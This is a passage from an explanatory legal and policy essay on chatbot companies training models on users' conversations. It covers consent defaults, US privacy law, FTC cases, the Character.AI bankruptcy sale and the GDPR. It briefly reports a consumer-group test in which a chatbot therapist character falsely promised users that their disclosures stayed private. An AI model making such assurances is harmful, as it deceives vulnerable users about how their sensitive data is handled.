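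Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that it later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude. The new rule applied only to new or resumed chats. Resuming an old chat probably made its earlier messages available for training too, because Anthropic says it may train on the entire related conversation. Agreeing also extended retention from 30 days to five years.

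Anthropic justified the change by saying the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The announcement stressed that users were always in control. In the TechCrunch article *Anthropic users face a new choice*, Loizos (2025) was sceptical and suggested that Anthropic needed the conversations to compete with OpenAI and Google. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company pointed to its blog post. Both explanations could be true, since better models would also make Anthropic more competitive.

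The criticism of the screen is harder to answer. The article on techyes predicted that many users would click the large button without changing the switch, or even reading about it. In Anthropic's defence, the company asked every existing user, and anyone who stopped using Claude contributed nothing. X was less open in 2024. *One Tech Tip*, an Associated Press article on ABC News, reported that X had quietly activated a setting that let its chatbot, Grok, train on users' data. Anthropic also let users change their minds later, although their data stays in models already trained and in training that has already started, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

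Companies tend to describe these arrangements in opt-in language. Anthropic writes in its policy log that it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft promises that "we will always ask first" and also describes the controls for opting out. A law that required companies to obtain the user's choice, but didn't specify the default setting, would probably permit both opt-in and opt-out designs.

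### Why people leave a default alone

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep default settings, and the first is effort. To refuse training in Copilot on the web, a user opens her profile icon, selects her name, opens the privacy menu and turns off two switches. This takes under a minute if she knows the switches exist, but it only slightly reduces a risk she can't measure.

People also take a default as a sign of what the person who set it thinks they should do, as McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein found in experiments (*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, 2006). OpenAI's label, which King and colleagues criticised for playing on guilt, probably strengthens that impression.

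Inattention is probably the main reason chatbot users keep the default setting. In the 2024 survey by Grosse and Ebert, only about one in seven regular users knew they could opt out. The rest could not have weighed the effort of opting out against the benefit.

These causes call for different remedies. A switch in the chat window reduces effort, and a question that users must answer before they can continue deals with inattention. Neither stops users from taking the default as advice if the company writes the question and pre-selects the answer, as Anthropic did. The causes also affect how to interpret a low opt-out rate. It is fair evidence of agreement if users know about the switch and leave it on because they don't mind, but not if they never knew about it.

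### Experiments and field data

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 tests of how defaults affect many kinds of choices. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for an intervention that leaves every option open. The effect varied widely between studies and tended to be larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

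The classic experiment on privacy is by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*. They asked members of an online research panel whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. They varied the wording beside a tick box and whether the box already contained a tick. The share who ended up on the list was:

| Wording beside the box | Users had to act to join | Users had to act to stay out |
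|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 48% | 74% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 69% | 96% |

The jump from 48% to 96%, often quoted as the effect of a default, combines two changes. With the wording held constant, switching the default added about 26 points, and the negative wording added about 21 more. The exact percentages would not carry over to chatbots, because panel members had already shown that they liked surveys and an unwanted email matters much less than having a medical conversation used for training. But wording would probably still have its own effect, which gives a company a second way to influence the result under either opt-in or opt-out.

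Financial privacy notices offer evidence from real customers with sensitive data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 US law, required banks and other financial firms to tell customers about their data sharing and let them opt out of some of it. The firms had sent an enormous number of notices by mid-2001. *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, Information Privacy, and the Limits of Default Rules* (Janger and Schwartz, 2002) discusses early reports that about 5% of customers or fewer had opted out. Many customers never read the notices, which were long and dull, so it is hard to tell whether those who didn't opt out didn't mind the sharing or didn't know about it.

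Apple's tracking prompt shows what happens when companies can't treat silence as consent. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission, through a standard prompt with two answers, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, apps could track users who hadn't found a setting to limit it. Flurry, an analytics firm, estimated that about 4% of daily users in the US allowed tracking in the first weeks, and about a quarter of users worldwide a year later. AppsFlyer, a competitor, put the figure above 40% of people who saw the prompt. The firms counted different apps and users, so the true rate is uncertain, but even the highest estimate is far below the share that financial firms kept under opt-out.

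A neutral question about training could well get more agreement than Apple's tracking prompt did. That prompt uses the unattractive word "track", and Apple had an interest in how people answered because it sells advertising itself. Users also see little benefit from tracking, whereas some might be glad to help improve a chatbot they use every day.

Cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask to store tracking files on a visitor's device, are the closest comparison to a chatbot's consent screen, because in both cases the company that wants the data designs the request. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site. When a banner listed the kinds of tracking with every box already ticked, around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted them all. With the boxes empty, fewer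 than 0.1% did. Most people ignored the banner or wanted to get past it as quickly as possible, so the default decided the outcome either way, and the low acceptance rate doesn't show that 99.9% of visitors objected to tracking.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested consent banner designs on 40 people. Moving the reject button from the first page to a later one, which added a single click, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the participants had to deal with the banner. Anthropic's pop-up put the switch on the first page, which is better than the worst banners, but the switch was in small print and already on.

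No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who refuse training. The closest figure comes from a small UK survey by Malki and colleagues, in which 7% said they had opted out. Anthropic must have a much better number, since it made every existing user answer, but it has not released it. Jennifer King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is very little transparency about what companies do with data once they use it for training. Outsiders have to estimate how many people refuse from the privacy choices people make with banks, phones and cookie banners.

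### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, but the refusal and agreement rates are in the general range of the field data. A chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 million of them have sensitive conversations, for instance about their health. Under an opt-out rule, 10% of the sensitive group and 5% of the other users refuse. Under an opt-in rule, 10% of the sensitive group and 20% of the other users agree.

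| Users whose chats enter training | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Users without sensitive chats | 85.5 million | 18 million |
| Users with sensitive chats | 9 million | 1 million |
| Total | 94.5 million | 19 million |
| Sensitive share of the total | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The sensitive users are twice as likely as the others to refuse, but so few people refuse under opt-out that this barely changes the training pool. Sensitive users make up 10% of all users and 9.5% of the pool. Opt-in reduces the number of sensitive users in training from 9 million to 1 million. It also removes 67.5 million people who had nothing sensitive to protect, which the company would count as the drawback of the rule.

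The default matters only for people who would neither refuse under one rule nor agree under the other. If a share *r* of a group refuses under opt-out and a share *a* agrees under opt-in, the default settles the matter for the remaining share:

1 − *r* − *a*

Whoever sets the default decides the outcome for 80% of the sensitive group (1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 8 million people, and for 75% of the others, or 67.5 million. Together, these people make up about three-quarters of users.

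The example counts only users, so it leaves out the husband of the woman with the numb hand. His wife's setting determines whether his diagnosis enters the training pool, even if he has never used a chatbot. The example also treats the 10% agreement rate among the sensitive group as fixed, when it depends on how the company asks.

### When companies work against a protective default

Lauren Willis, an American law professor, argued in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that people are much less likely to stick with a default when a company wants them to leave it. Her main example is bank overdrafts. In 2010 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. Otherwise, the bank would normally decline the payment without a fee. Regulators expected this default to protect the people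 who paid the most in fees.

Banks earned a great deal from those fees, so they tried to get customers to opt in. They asked in branches, at cash machines, by post, by phone and online, made it very easy to say yes, and let customers believe that opting in would save them money. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, surveyed people who had opted in. About 60% said one reason was to avoid a fee for having a debit card declined, though banks do not generally charge one, and around half said they opted in partly so the bank would stop asking.

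The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, found in 2013 that the share of new customers who opted in to overdraft coverage ranged from under 10% at some banks to more than 40% at others. The legal default was the same everywhere, so much of the difference probably came from how hard the banks tried to get customers to opt in. Customers who had overdrawn most often before the rule had the most to lose by giving up its protection, yet about 45% of them opted in, a much higher rate than among other customers.

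Some of this would carry over to chatbots. A chatbot company controls the whole screen, can test hundreds of versions of a question, and can ask when a worried user most wants an answer. But a heavy overdrafter could be worth hundreds of dollars a year to a bank, while one more person's chats are worth very little to a company that already has millions, so the company has less reason to pursue any single user. Still, showing everyone another pop-up costs it almost nothing.

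If repeated requests raised agreement to 60% in both groups of the invented example, the opt-in rule would put 60 million people in the training pool, including 6 million with sensitive chats. That 10% share would be slightly higher than under opt-out, because people with sensitive chats would no longer be more likely than others to refuse. If a law specified only the switch's starting position, Anthropic could show its 2025 pop-up with the switch off, then show it again every week until the user turned it on.

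## US law: a different default for each kind of data

American federal law has protective defaults besides the overdraft rule that banks worked so hard to get around. Congress has written separate privacy rules for medical records, bank records, children's websites, video rentals and phone calls, and a person who does nothing gets a different result under each. Notice and consent applies to data that none of these laws covers, including most chat logs.

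### Defaults in five federal laws

Several of these laws restrict only what a company discloses to others. They do little to limit training, because a company that trains its own model on its customers' records may not be disclosing anything.

| Data | Main law | What happens if the person does nothing | Does the law restrict the company's own training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | HIPAA, 1996 | The clinic may use them for treatment, payment and running the practice, and for some listed public purposes; most other uses are barred | Usually, unless the clinic de-identifies the records |
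| Bank records | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | After giving notice, the bank may share them with outside companies | No |
| Data from children under 13 | COPPA, 1998 | With few exceptions, the service may not collect them | Yes |
| Video rentals | Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | The company may not reveal what a named customer watched | No |
| Telephone records | Communications Act, as amended in 1996 | The carrier may use them to provide service and, after notice, to market related services; it may not give them to outside marketing partners | Yes, but only for details such as numbers and times, not for what callers said |

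The video law is strict but narrow. Congress passed it after a newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Companies need a customer's written consent before they disclose such a list, and customers can sue if they don't get it. But a streaming service can still use everyone's viewing history to improve its own recommendations. The financial law also allows this kind of internal use, and its default is weaker. If a bank kept its support chatbot's conversations with customers, the opt-out that so few people used in 2001 would not stop the bank from training on them.

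In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet carriers, adopted rules requiring broadband providers to get customers' opt-in consent before using or sharing sensitive data, including health information and the content of communications. Congress repealed the rules in 2017, using a procedure that also bars the agency from adopting substantially similar ones. The rules would not have covered chatbot makers.

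The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) comes closest to an opt-in rule for training. A service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's personal information. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulations under the act, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Operators now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, as the FTC explained when it announced the changes.

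In its commentary on the new rule, which American Legal Blogger quotes, the FTC wrote that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is "not integral to the website or online service" and requires consent. Parents must therefore agree separately before a homework app sends children's chats to an outside AI company for training, but if the app's own developer does the training, their original consent may be enough, provided the notice mentioned the training.

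COPPA's protection also ends when a child turns 13, and federal law treats a 14-year-old's chat log much as it treats an adult's. King and colleagues found that four of the six developers they studied appear to include children's chats in training. Many of those children are probably teenagers, since most of the general chatbots have a minimum age of 13 or higher.

### One diagnosis in a clinic's file and in a chat log

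Suppose the woman with the numb hand tells her doctor about her symptom and her husband's diagnosis, and the doctor types this into her file. That evening she types the same words into a chatbot.

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the doctor's copy. The doctor may use it to treat her, bill her insurer and run the practice. The rule also permits some other uses, such as reports to public health authorities. Most other uses, including selling the file, require her signed authorisation. An outside firm that handles the file for the practice, such as a transcription service, must accept similar duties by contract.

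None of this applies to the chatbot company's copy. The rule covers only health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, health-care providers who bill electronically, and their contractors. Congress wrote this part of HIPAA largely to standardise electronic insurance claims, so its privacy protection depends on who holds the information. A company that runs a consumer chatbot isn't the woman's provider or insurer and isn't working for either.

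If the clinic had offered its patients a chatbot, the company supplying it would have had to sign a HIPAA contract, and HIPAA would cover the conversation. If the doctor had pasted the note into a personal chatbot account, the doctor would probably have violated HIPAA, but the chatbot company would still have no HIPAA duties towards its copy. The woman has a legal right to a copy of her file, but if she uploaded it to the chatbot, HIPAA wouldn't protect the uploaded copy either.

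Even in the clinic, the protective default covers only identifiable records. One way to de-identify a record under HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient, relatives or members of the household. This would remove the husband's name, his date of birth and the month of his diagnosis, because the rule allows only the year to remain. The clinic could then train a model on the remaining data, or sell it, without asking anyone. Even so, no chatbot company has publicly committed to a standard this strict for consumer chats.

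A clinic might also argue that training on identifiable records is "quality improvement", which the rule counts as part of running a practice. This argument is plausible for a tool used only inside the clinic, but much weaker for a supplier that wants to improve a product it sells to all its customers.

### Broken promises and unfair practices

For data that the sectoral laws don't cover, the main federal protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

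The FTC can treat a practice as deceptive even when the company has disclosed it. In 2009 it brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers to install software that tracked almost everything they did online. Sears disclosed the tracking only deep inside a long licence agreement, and the FTC treated that disclosure as inadequate. The same reasoning could apply to the feedback buttons that override a training opt-out. A user who has turned training off has good reason to think her chats are excluded, and a sentence on a help page may not be enough to correct that belief. The FTC does not appear to have tested this argument in a case about a chatbot.

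In February 2024, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to adopt looser data practices, such as using its customers' data for AI training, and to tell people only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its privacy policy. They cited two precedents. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, with changing its policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had widened the list of third parties it could share data with.

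The warning would probably not have stopped Anthropic's 2025 change, because the company showed existing users the new terms before training on any old chat they resumed. A silent change covering years of stored conversations would be much more like the two precedents.

The FTC's unfairness authority could in principle reach a company that discloses everything, which its deception authority cannot. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and the most likely harm from training is a small chance that a model later reproduces something private. The company would also argue that users could avoid the harm by opting out. The agency could cite surveys like Grosse and Ebert's, in which most regular users didn't know the opt-out existed, and argue that people can't reasonably avoid a harm if they don't know they can opt out. That argument is respectable, but it would be a new use of the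 authority.

The 2023 case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, shows how much easier the FTC's job is when a specific statute applies. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. Children's speech differs from adults', so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa's algorithm to understand children. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the FTC's guidance to businesses on the case.

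COPPA lets a company keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected, and the FTC did not accept improving Amazon's algorithm as a reason to keep it forever. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also accepted a ban on using recordings and location data to create or improve any data product after customers had asked for their deletion. The case therefore restricted training through rules on retention and deletion. No such statute covered adults' recordings, so the FTC relied on Amazon's own promises and on unfairness under Section 5. The agency can seek civil penalties under COPPA but usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

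### Orders to delete models

Deleting data after a company has trained on it leaves the company with the benefit, so the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete the resulting models and algorithms too. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy the models and algorithms it had built using biometric information from users' photos. In 2022 it obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over data collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss app. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models derived from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

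These precedents would be hard to apply to a large chatbot. Everalbum's face-recognition model depended heavily on the photos at issue. A chatbot's model learns from vast amounts of web text, books and code as well as from chats, so many judges would consider it disproportionate to destroy the whole model because some conversations were used unlawfully. A narrower order might cover only a safety classifier or the version of the model trained on those chats. The companies in these three cases settled, so no court had to decide how far the remedy goes. King and colleagues reported in 2025 that the FTC had not yet taken action against a large developer of language models for privacy violations.

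### Chatbot companies under investigation and in bankruptcy

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders for a fact-finding study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

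Much of the agency's other AI work has concerned what companies claim and what their chatbots tell people. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) describes a focus on exaggerated advertising for AI products, though the agency can still allege deception in privacy cases. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which developers could be guilty of false advertising if they steer a model's answers towards undisclosed goals other than accuracy. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that this would violate free speech. The proposal concerns models' answers, so it would not protect users' chat logs.

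State attorneys general have challenged training use more directly. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, some of them presented as therapists or doctors. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the state alleges that the company failed to get parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. Unlike most US privacy cases against chatbot companies, these allegations concern training use itself.

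Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Two days later, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions, including not training models on chats beyond what users had consented to, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The filing also describes a test by consumer groups in which a therapist character promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

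Bankruptcy law's default for personal data depends on the company's notice. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, a sale that breaks the policy needs a review by a privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. This safeguard does not apply if the policy allows the transfer. Character Technologies argued that its policy did, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies appointed one on 18 November.

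In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Under the terms then proposed, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to opt out or delete their data. The states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale.

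The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had offered more than $32 million and would keep the platform running. Users could therefore keep their characters and histories only if the chats were transferred too. The company also promised to exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale.

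The company's explanation is reasonable for a user who wants to continue a conversation, but it doesn't justify freeing the new owner from the old owner's promises. A press release about the buyer's commitment to privacy is weaker than a term in the contract. The sale also includes models that may have learned from minors' accounts, and excluding those accounts doesn't settle what happens to the models. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

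### State privacy laws

Most of the new general privacy rules in the US come from the states. The California Consumer Privacy Act allows companies to collect personal data but gives residents rights over it, including the rights to know what a company holds, correct it, delete it, opt out of its sale, and limit the use of sensitive information such as health data.

Some of these rights are narrow when applied to chat logs. A company that trains its own model on chats isn't selling them, so the right to opt out of sales doesn't stop it. The right to limit the use of sensitive information doesn't apply when the company's purpose isn't to infer characteristics about the person. A developer could say that it trains on health conversations to improve its answers, not to work out who is ill. The right to delete covers only information that the company collected from the person making the request.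 The woman could have her chat deleted, but her husband apparently could not, because the company got his diagnosis from her.

California also requires that a company's use of data be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collecting it, or to another compatible purpose. Under the state's regulations, this depends partly on what consumers reasonably expect. In 2025 the state's attorney general used this rule in a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a medical information website that had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. It is less clear whether people expect a chatbot company to train on their conversations. Developers would answer that the practice is common and disclosed, but survey evidence suggests that most users had no clear expectation, at least in 2024.

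Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act goes further. Even with consent, companies may collect, process or share sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. The law applies to data handling from April 2026. The woman requested an answer about her hand, and the company can give her one without training on the question, as it does for its business customers. To justify training, a company would have to argue that it can't maintain a chatbot without fresh conversations. That argument might work for a safety classifier that has to keep up with new kinds of abuse, but it seems weak for general improvement.

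Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 uses opt-in. A company needs consent to collect a person's health data beyond what is necessary for a product or service that person requested, and the law defines collecting to include retaining and processing. Because the husband requested nothing, the law, read literally, would require his consent before the company even stored his wife's question. That is hard to reconcile with how people use chatbots, and a court would probably look for a way round that reading. But the law does recognise his interest, unlike a setting in his wife's account.

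Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This disclosure is clearer than the vague word "improve" and cheap to provide, but few people read privacy policies. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expect it to have limited effect because the summaries are high-level and the law is hard to enforce.

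Laws written for chatbots deal mostly with safety. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) names statutes in California, New York and Connecticut that restrict companion chatbots, and California's lets users sue. Utah, however, has protected privacy since 2025 by barring suppliers of mental health chatbots, with some exceptions, from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. Like the video rental law, Utah's law restricts disclosure but does little to restrict suppliers' own training.

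Three more states, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama, have passed general privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont's broader law follows in 2028 (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). A company could set a separate default for each state, but it would have to know where each user lives, and it may eventually be simpler to apply the strictest rule everywhere.

### Federal bills after the November 2026 elections

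Congress has tried repeatedly to replace this patchwork. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have required companies to minimise the data they collect, but the full House never voted on it. The American Privacy Rights Act failed in 2024. Both would have overridden many state laws, and Quinlan reports that lawmakers from California and other states helped stop some of these efforts for that reason.

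Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. Supporters presented it at a June hearing as an American alternative to Europe's regulations, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that backers described it as a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies. A national standard would spare companies from complying with dozens of differing laws. But if it replaced Maryland's rule with a weaker one, Maryland residents would lose a protective default they already have.

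The elections on 3 November 2026 made that outcome much less likely. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, which upsets the Republican plan to override state privacy and AI laws (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists federal privacy legislation and closer oversight of the FTC among the new committee leaders' possible priorities. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the dispute over whether to override state laws remains.

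In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that use their personal data, including to train AI, without their express prior consent. The bill would create an opt-in rule for chat logs. In September 2026, Quinlan quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, who saw no bipartisan privacy bill with meaningful momentum.

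### The free-speech limit on opt-in rules

An opt-in law would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. Companies have challenged privacy rules under it since the 1990s, and the first important ruling concerned telephone records. The 1996 law required a customer's "approval" before a carrier used call records for anything beyond providing the service, but it didn't define the word. In 1998 the FCC decided that "approval" meant opt-in consent for much marketing. US West, a telephone company, argued that the rule restricted its speech to its customers.

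In *US West v. FCC* (1999), a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It treated the rule as a restriction on commercial speech, which US courts uphold only if the government has a substantial interest and the rule directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The court was not satisfied that the FCC had shown a real harm to privacy. It also faulted the agency for not properly considering opt-out. The FCC had assumed that many customers cared about privacy but wouldn't bother to opt out, and the judges called this speculation.

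The FCC switched to opt-out for much of the carriers' own marketing. In 2007 it brought back opt-in only when a carrier shares call records with joint venture partners and independent contractors for marketing. Another appeals court upheld that rule in *NCTA v. FCC* (2009). It reasoned that customers have an interest in controlling who receives their information, that a carrier has less control over data after sharing them, and that the difference between opt-in and opt-out is one of degree. The government had to show a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose, not that it had picked the least restrictive rule available.

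The Supreme Court made such laws harder to defend in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling, and drug companies from using, records of a doctor's prescriptions for marketing unless the doctor consented. Others, including researchers and people urging doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs, could still use the records. The Court struck the law down 6–3 because it singled out particular speakers and a particular message. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, also saw a strong argument that information of this kind is itself speech. But he suggested that Vermont would have had a better case with a law like HIPAA, which allows disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances.

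A chatbot company that wanted to challenge an opt-in rule for training could start from *Sorrell*. It could argue that chat logs are information it uses to build a product that produces text, so a ban on using them without consent restricts the information needed to create speech. A law that applied only to AI developers, while letting advertisers and data brokers use the same conversations, would single out one group much as Vermont's did. The company could also propose a milder law that made it ask a neutral question, with no answer selected in advance, and required users to respond. This would deal with inattention without treating everyone who ignores a screen as having refused. An opt-in rule would also exclude the chats of many people with nothing sensitive to protect, and a judge might well find that more restrictive than the goal requires.

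The government would first reply that training isn't communication. US West wanted to use its records to talk to customers, and the drug companies wanted to persuade doctors. A developer adjusting a model's parameters isn't saying anything to anyone, and the law would leave the developer free to publish what it likes. An Illinois court took a similar view in 2021, in the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the internet to build a face-recognition system. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans. The court accepted that the First Amendment was relevant but held that the consent rule was a justified limit on how Clearview gathered its data. This was only a trial court ruling, but the facts were closer to AI training than those of any of the telephone cases.

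The government also now has evidence that the FCC didn't have in 1999. The experiments on defaults and Grosse and Ebert's survey suggest that many people who don't opt out never made a choice. The privacy interest is also stronger, because a conversation about a frightening symptom reveals more than a list of phone numbers and is the user's own speech. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court acknowledged that people speak less freely when they fear that others will make their private conversations public, although it ruled for the broadcaster.

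An opt-in rule for health conversations and other sensitive chats would probably survive a legal challenge if it applied to every company and to most secondary uses. Maryland's and Washington's laws have roughly this form, although Maryland's does not rely on consent. A rule that covered all chats but applied only to AI training would be much more vulnerable. An opt-out rule would face the least legal risk, which gives a cautious American legislator a reason to choose it regardless of the evidence about defaults.

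## EU law: what the GDPR requires before conversations are used for training

An opt-in rule for training would meet less constitutional resistance in the EU than in the United States, because data protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU. But the GDPR contains no such rule, and no article about training AI. A chatbot company must follow general rules adopted in 2016 when it trains on conversations, and it must be able to show a regulator that it has done so.

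Suppose the woman with the numb hand lives in Lille. The GDPR exempts her because she is handling her husband's data for purely personal reasons, but it covers the chatbot company, even one based in California, because the company offers its service to people in the EU. Her husband has rights against the company too, since the log contains his name and details of his illness.

The main guidance for such a case is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators. The Irish regulator had asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. National regulators should take the utmost account of the opinion, but they must still judge each company themselves.

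### Purpose and legal basis

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. The simplest way to comply is to name training as a purpose when the user starts typing. The EDPB expects some detail, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do and whether the company plans to sell it. A statement that the company uses chats to "improve our services" would probably be too vague.

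Chats that a company collected before it announced any training are harder to train on. Article 6(4) allows reuse for a compatible purpose and lists what the company has to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. For a medical question typed under a promise of no training, context and sensitivity would both weigh against reuse. The FTC mainly warns companies against making retroactive changes quietly. EU law is stricter, because even a well-publicised change has to pass the compatibility test unless users consent.

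The company also needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to train on chats. Only consent, contract and legitimate interest could plausibly apply, and the law doesn't rank one above another.

If the company relied on consent, it would need the woman to opt in. Her agreement must be specific, informed and freely given, and she must express it through a clear action. In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had its training switch already on, so it would probably have failed this standard as a request for consent. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

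The GDPR's contract basis covers only the data use a company needs to deliver its service. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 German case involving Meta that the use must be objectively indispensable for that purpose. A chatbot can answer a question without training on it, so this basis probably can't justify training. In April 2023 the Italian regulator told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as its basis for training and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which doesn't require it to ask users first.

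### The legitimate interest test on a chat log

The legitimate interests test covers the interest, the need for the data and the effect on people's rights. A company should document its reasoning before it starts using the data.

The first part of the legitimate interest test is easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. It also lists fraud detection, which would help a company that trains a safety classifier on flagged chats.

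Necessity is harder to show, and it is where the GDPR comes closest to requiring opt-in for ordinary chats. The company must show that training on the logs would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method, such as training without personal data, would do. Regulators should also look at the volume of data, so a company that trains on 80 million people's chats should be able to explain why 8 million wouldn't be enough.

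Courts and their advisers haven't always agreed on how well a less intrusive alternative must work. The EDPB refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose just as effectively. In a 2008 case about Germany's register of foreigners, an adviser to the Court of Justice argued for a stricter test, under which a less intrusive system should replace the existing one if it works adequately, even if the existing one is more convenient. On that view, a developer that could build a good chatbot from volunteers' conversations would have to do so, even if using everyone's conversations would make it slightly better.

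In October 2024 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors for marketing. The court pointed out that the association could have told members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. A chatbot company could ask its users just as easily, since they regularly use its service. If asking always counts as a less intrusive alternative, a company that deals directly with its users could seldom rely on legitimate interest for anything beyond running the service.

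That conclusion probably goes too far. The tennis association passed data to outsiders, including a gambling company, while a chatbot developer keeps the logs and trains its own model. The developer could also argue that asking for consent would be much less effective, because most people ignore the question and the volunteers might not resemble the other users. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the extra conversations improve the model, and companies publish little about this.

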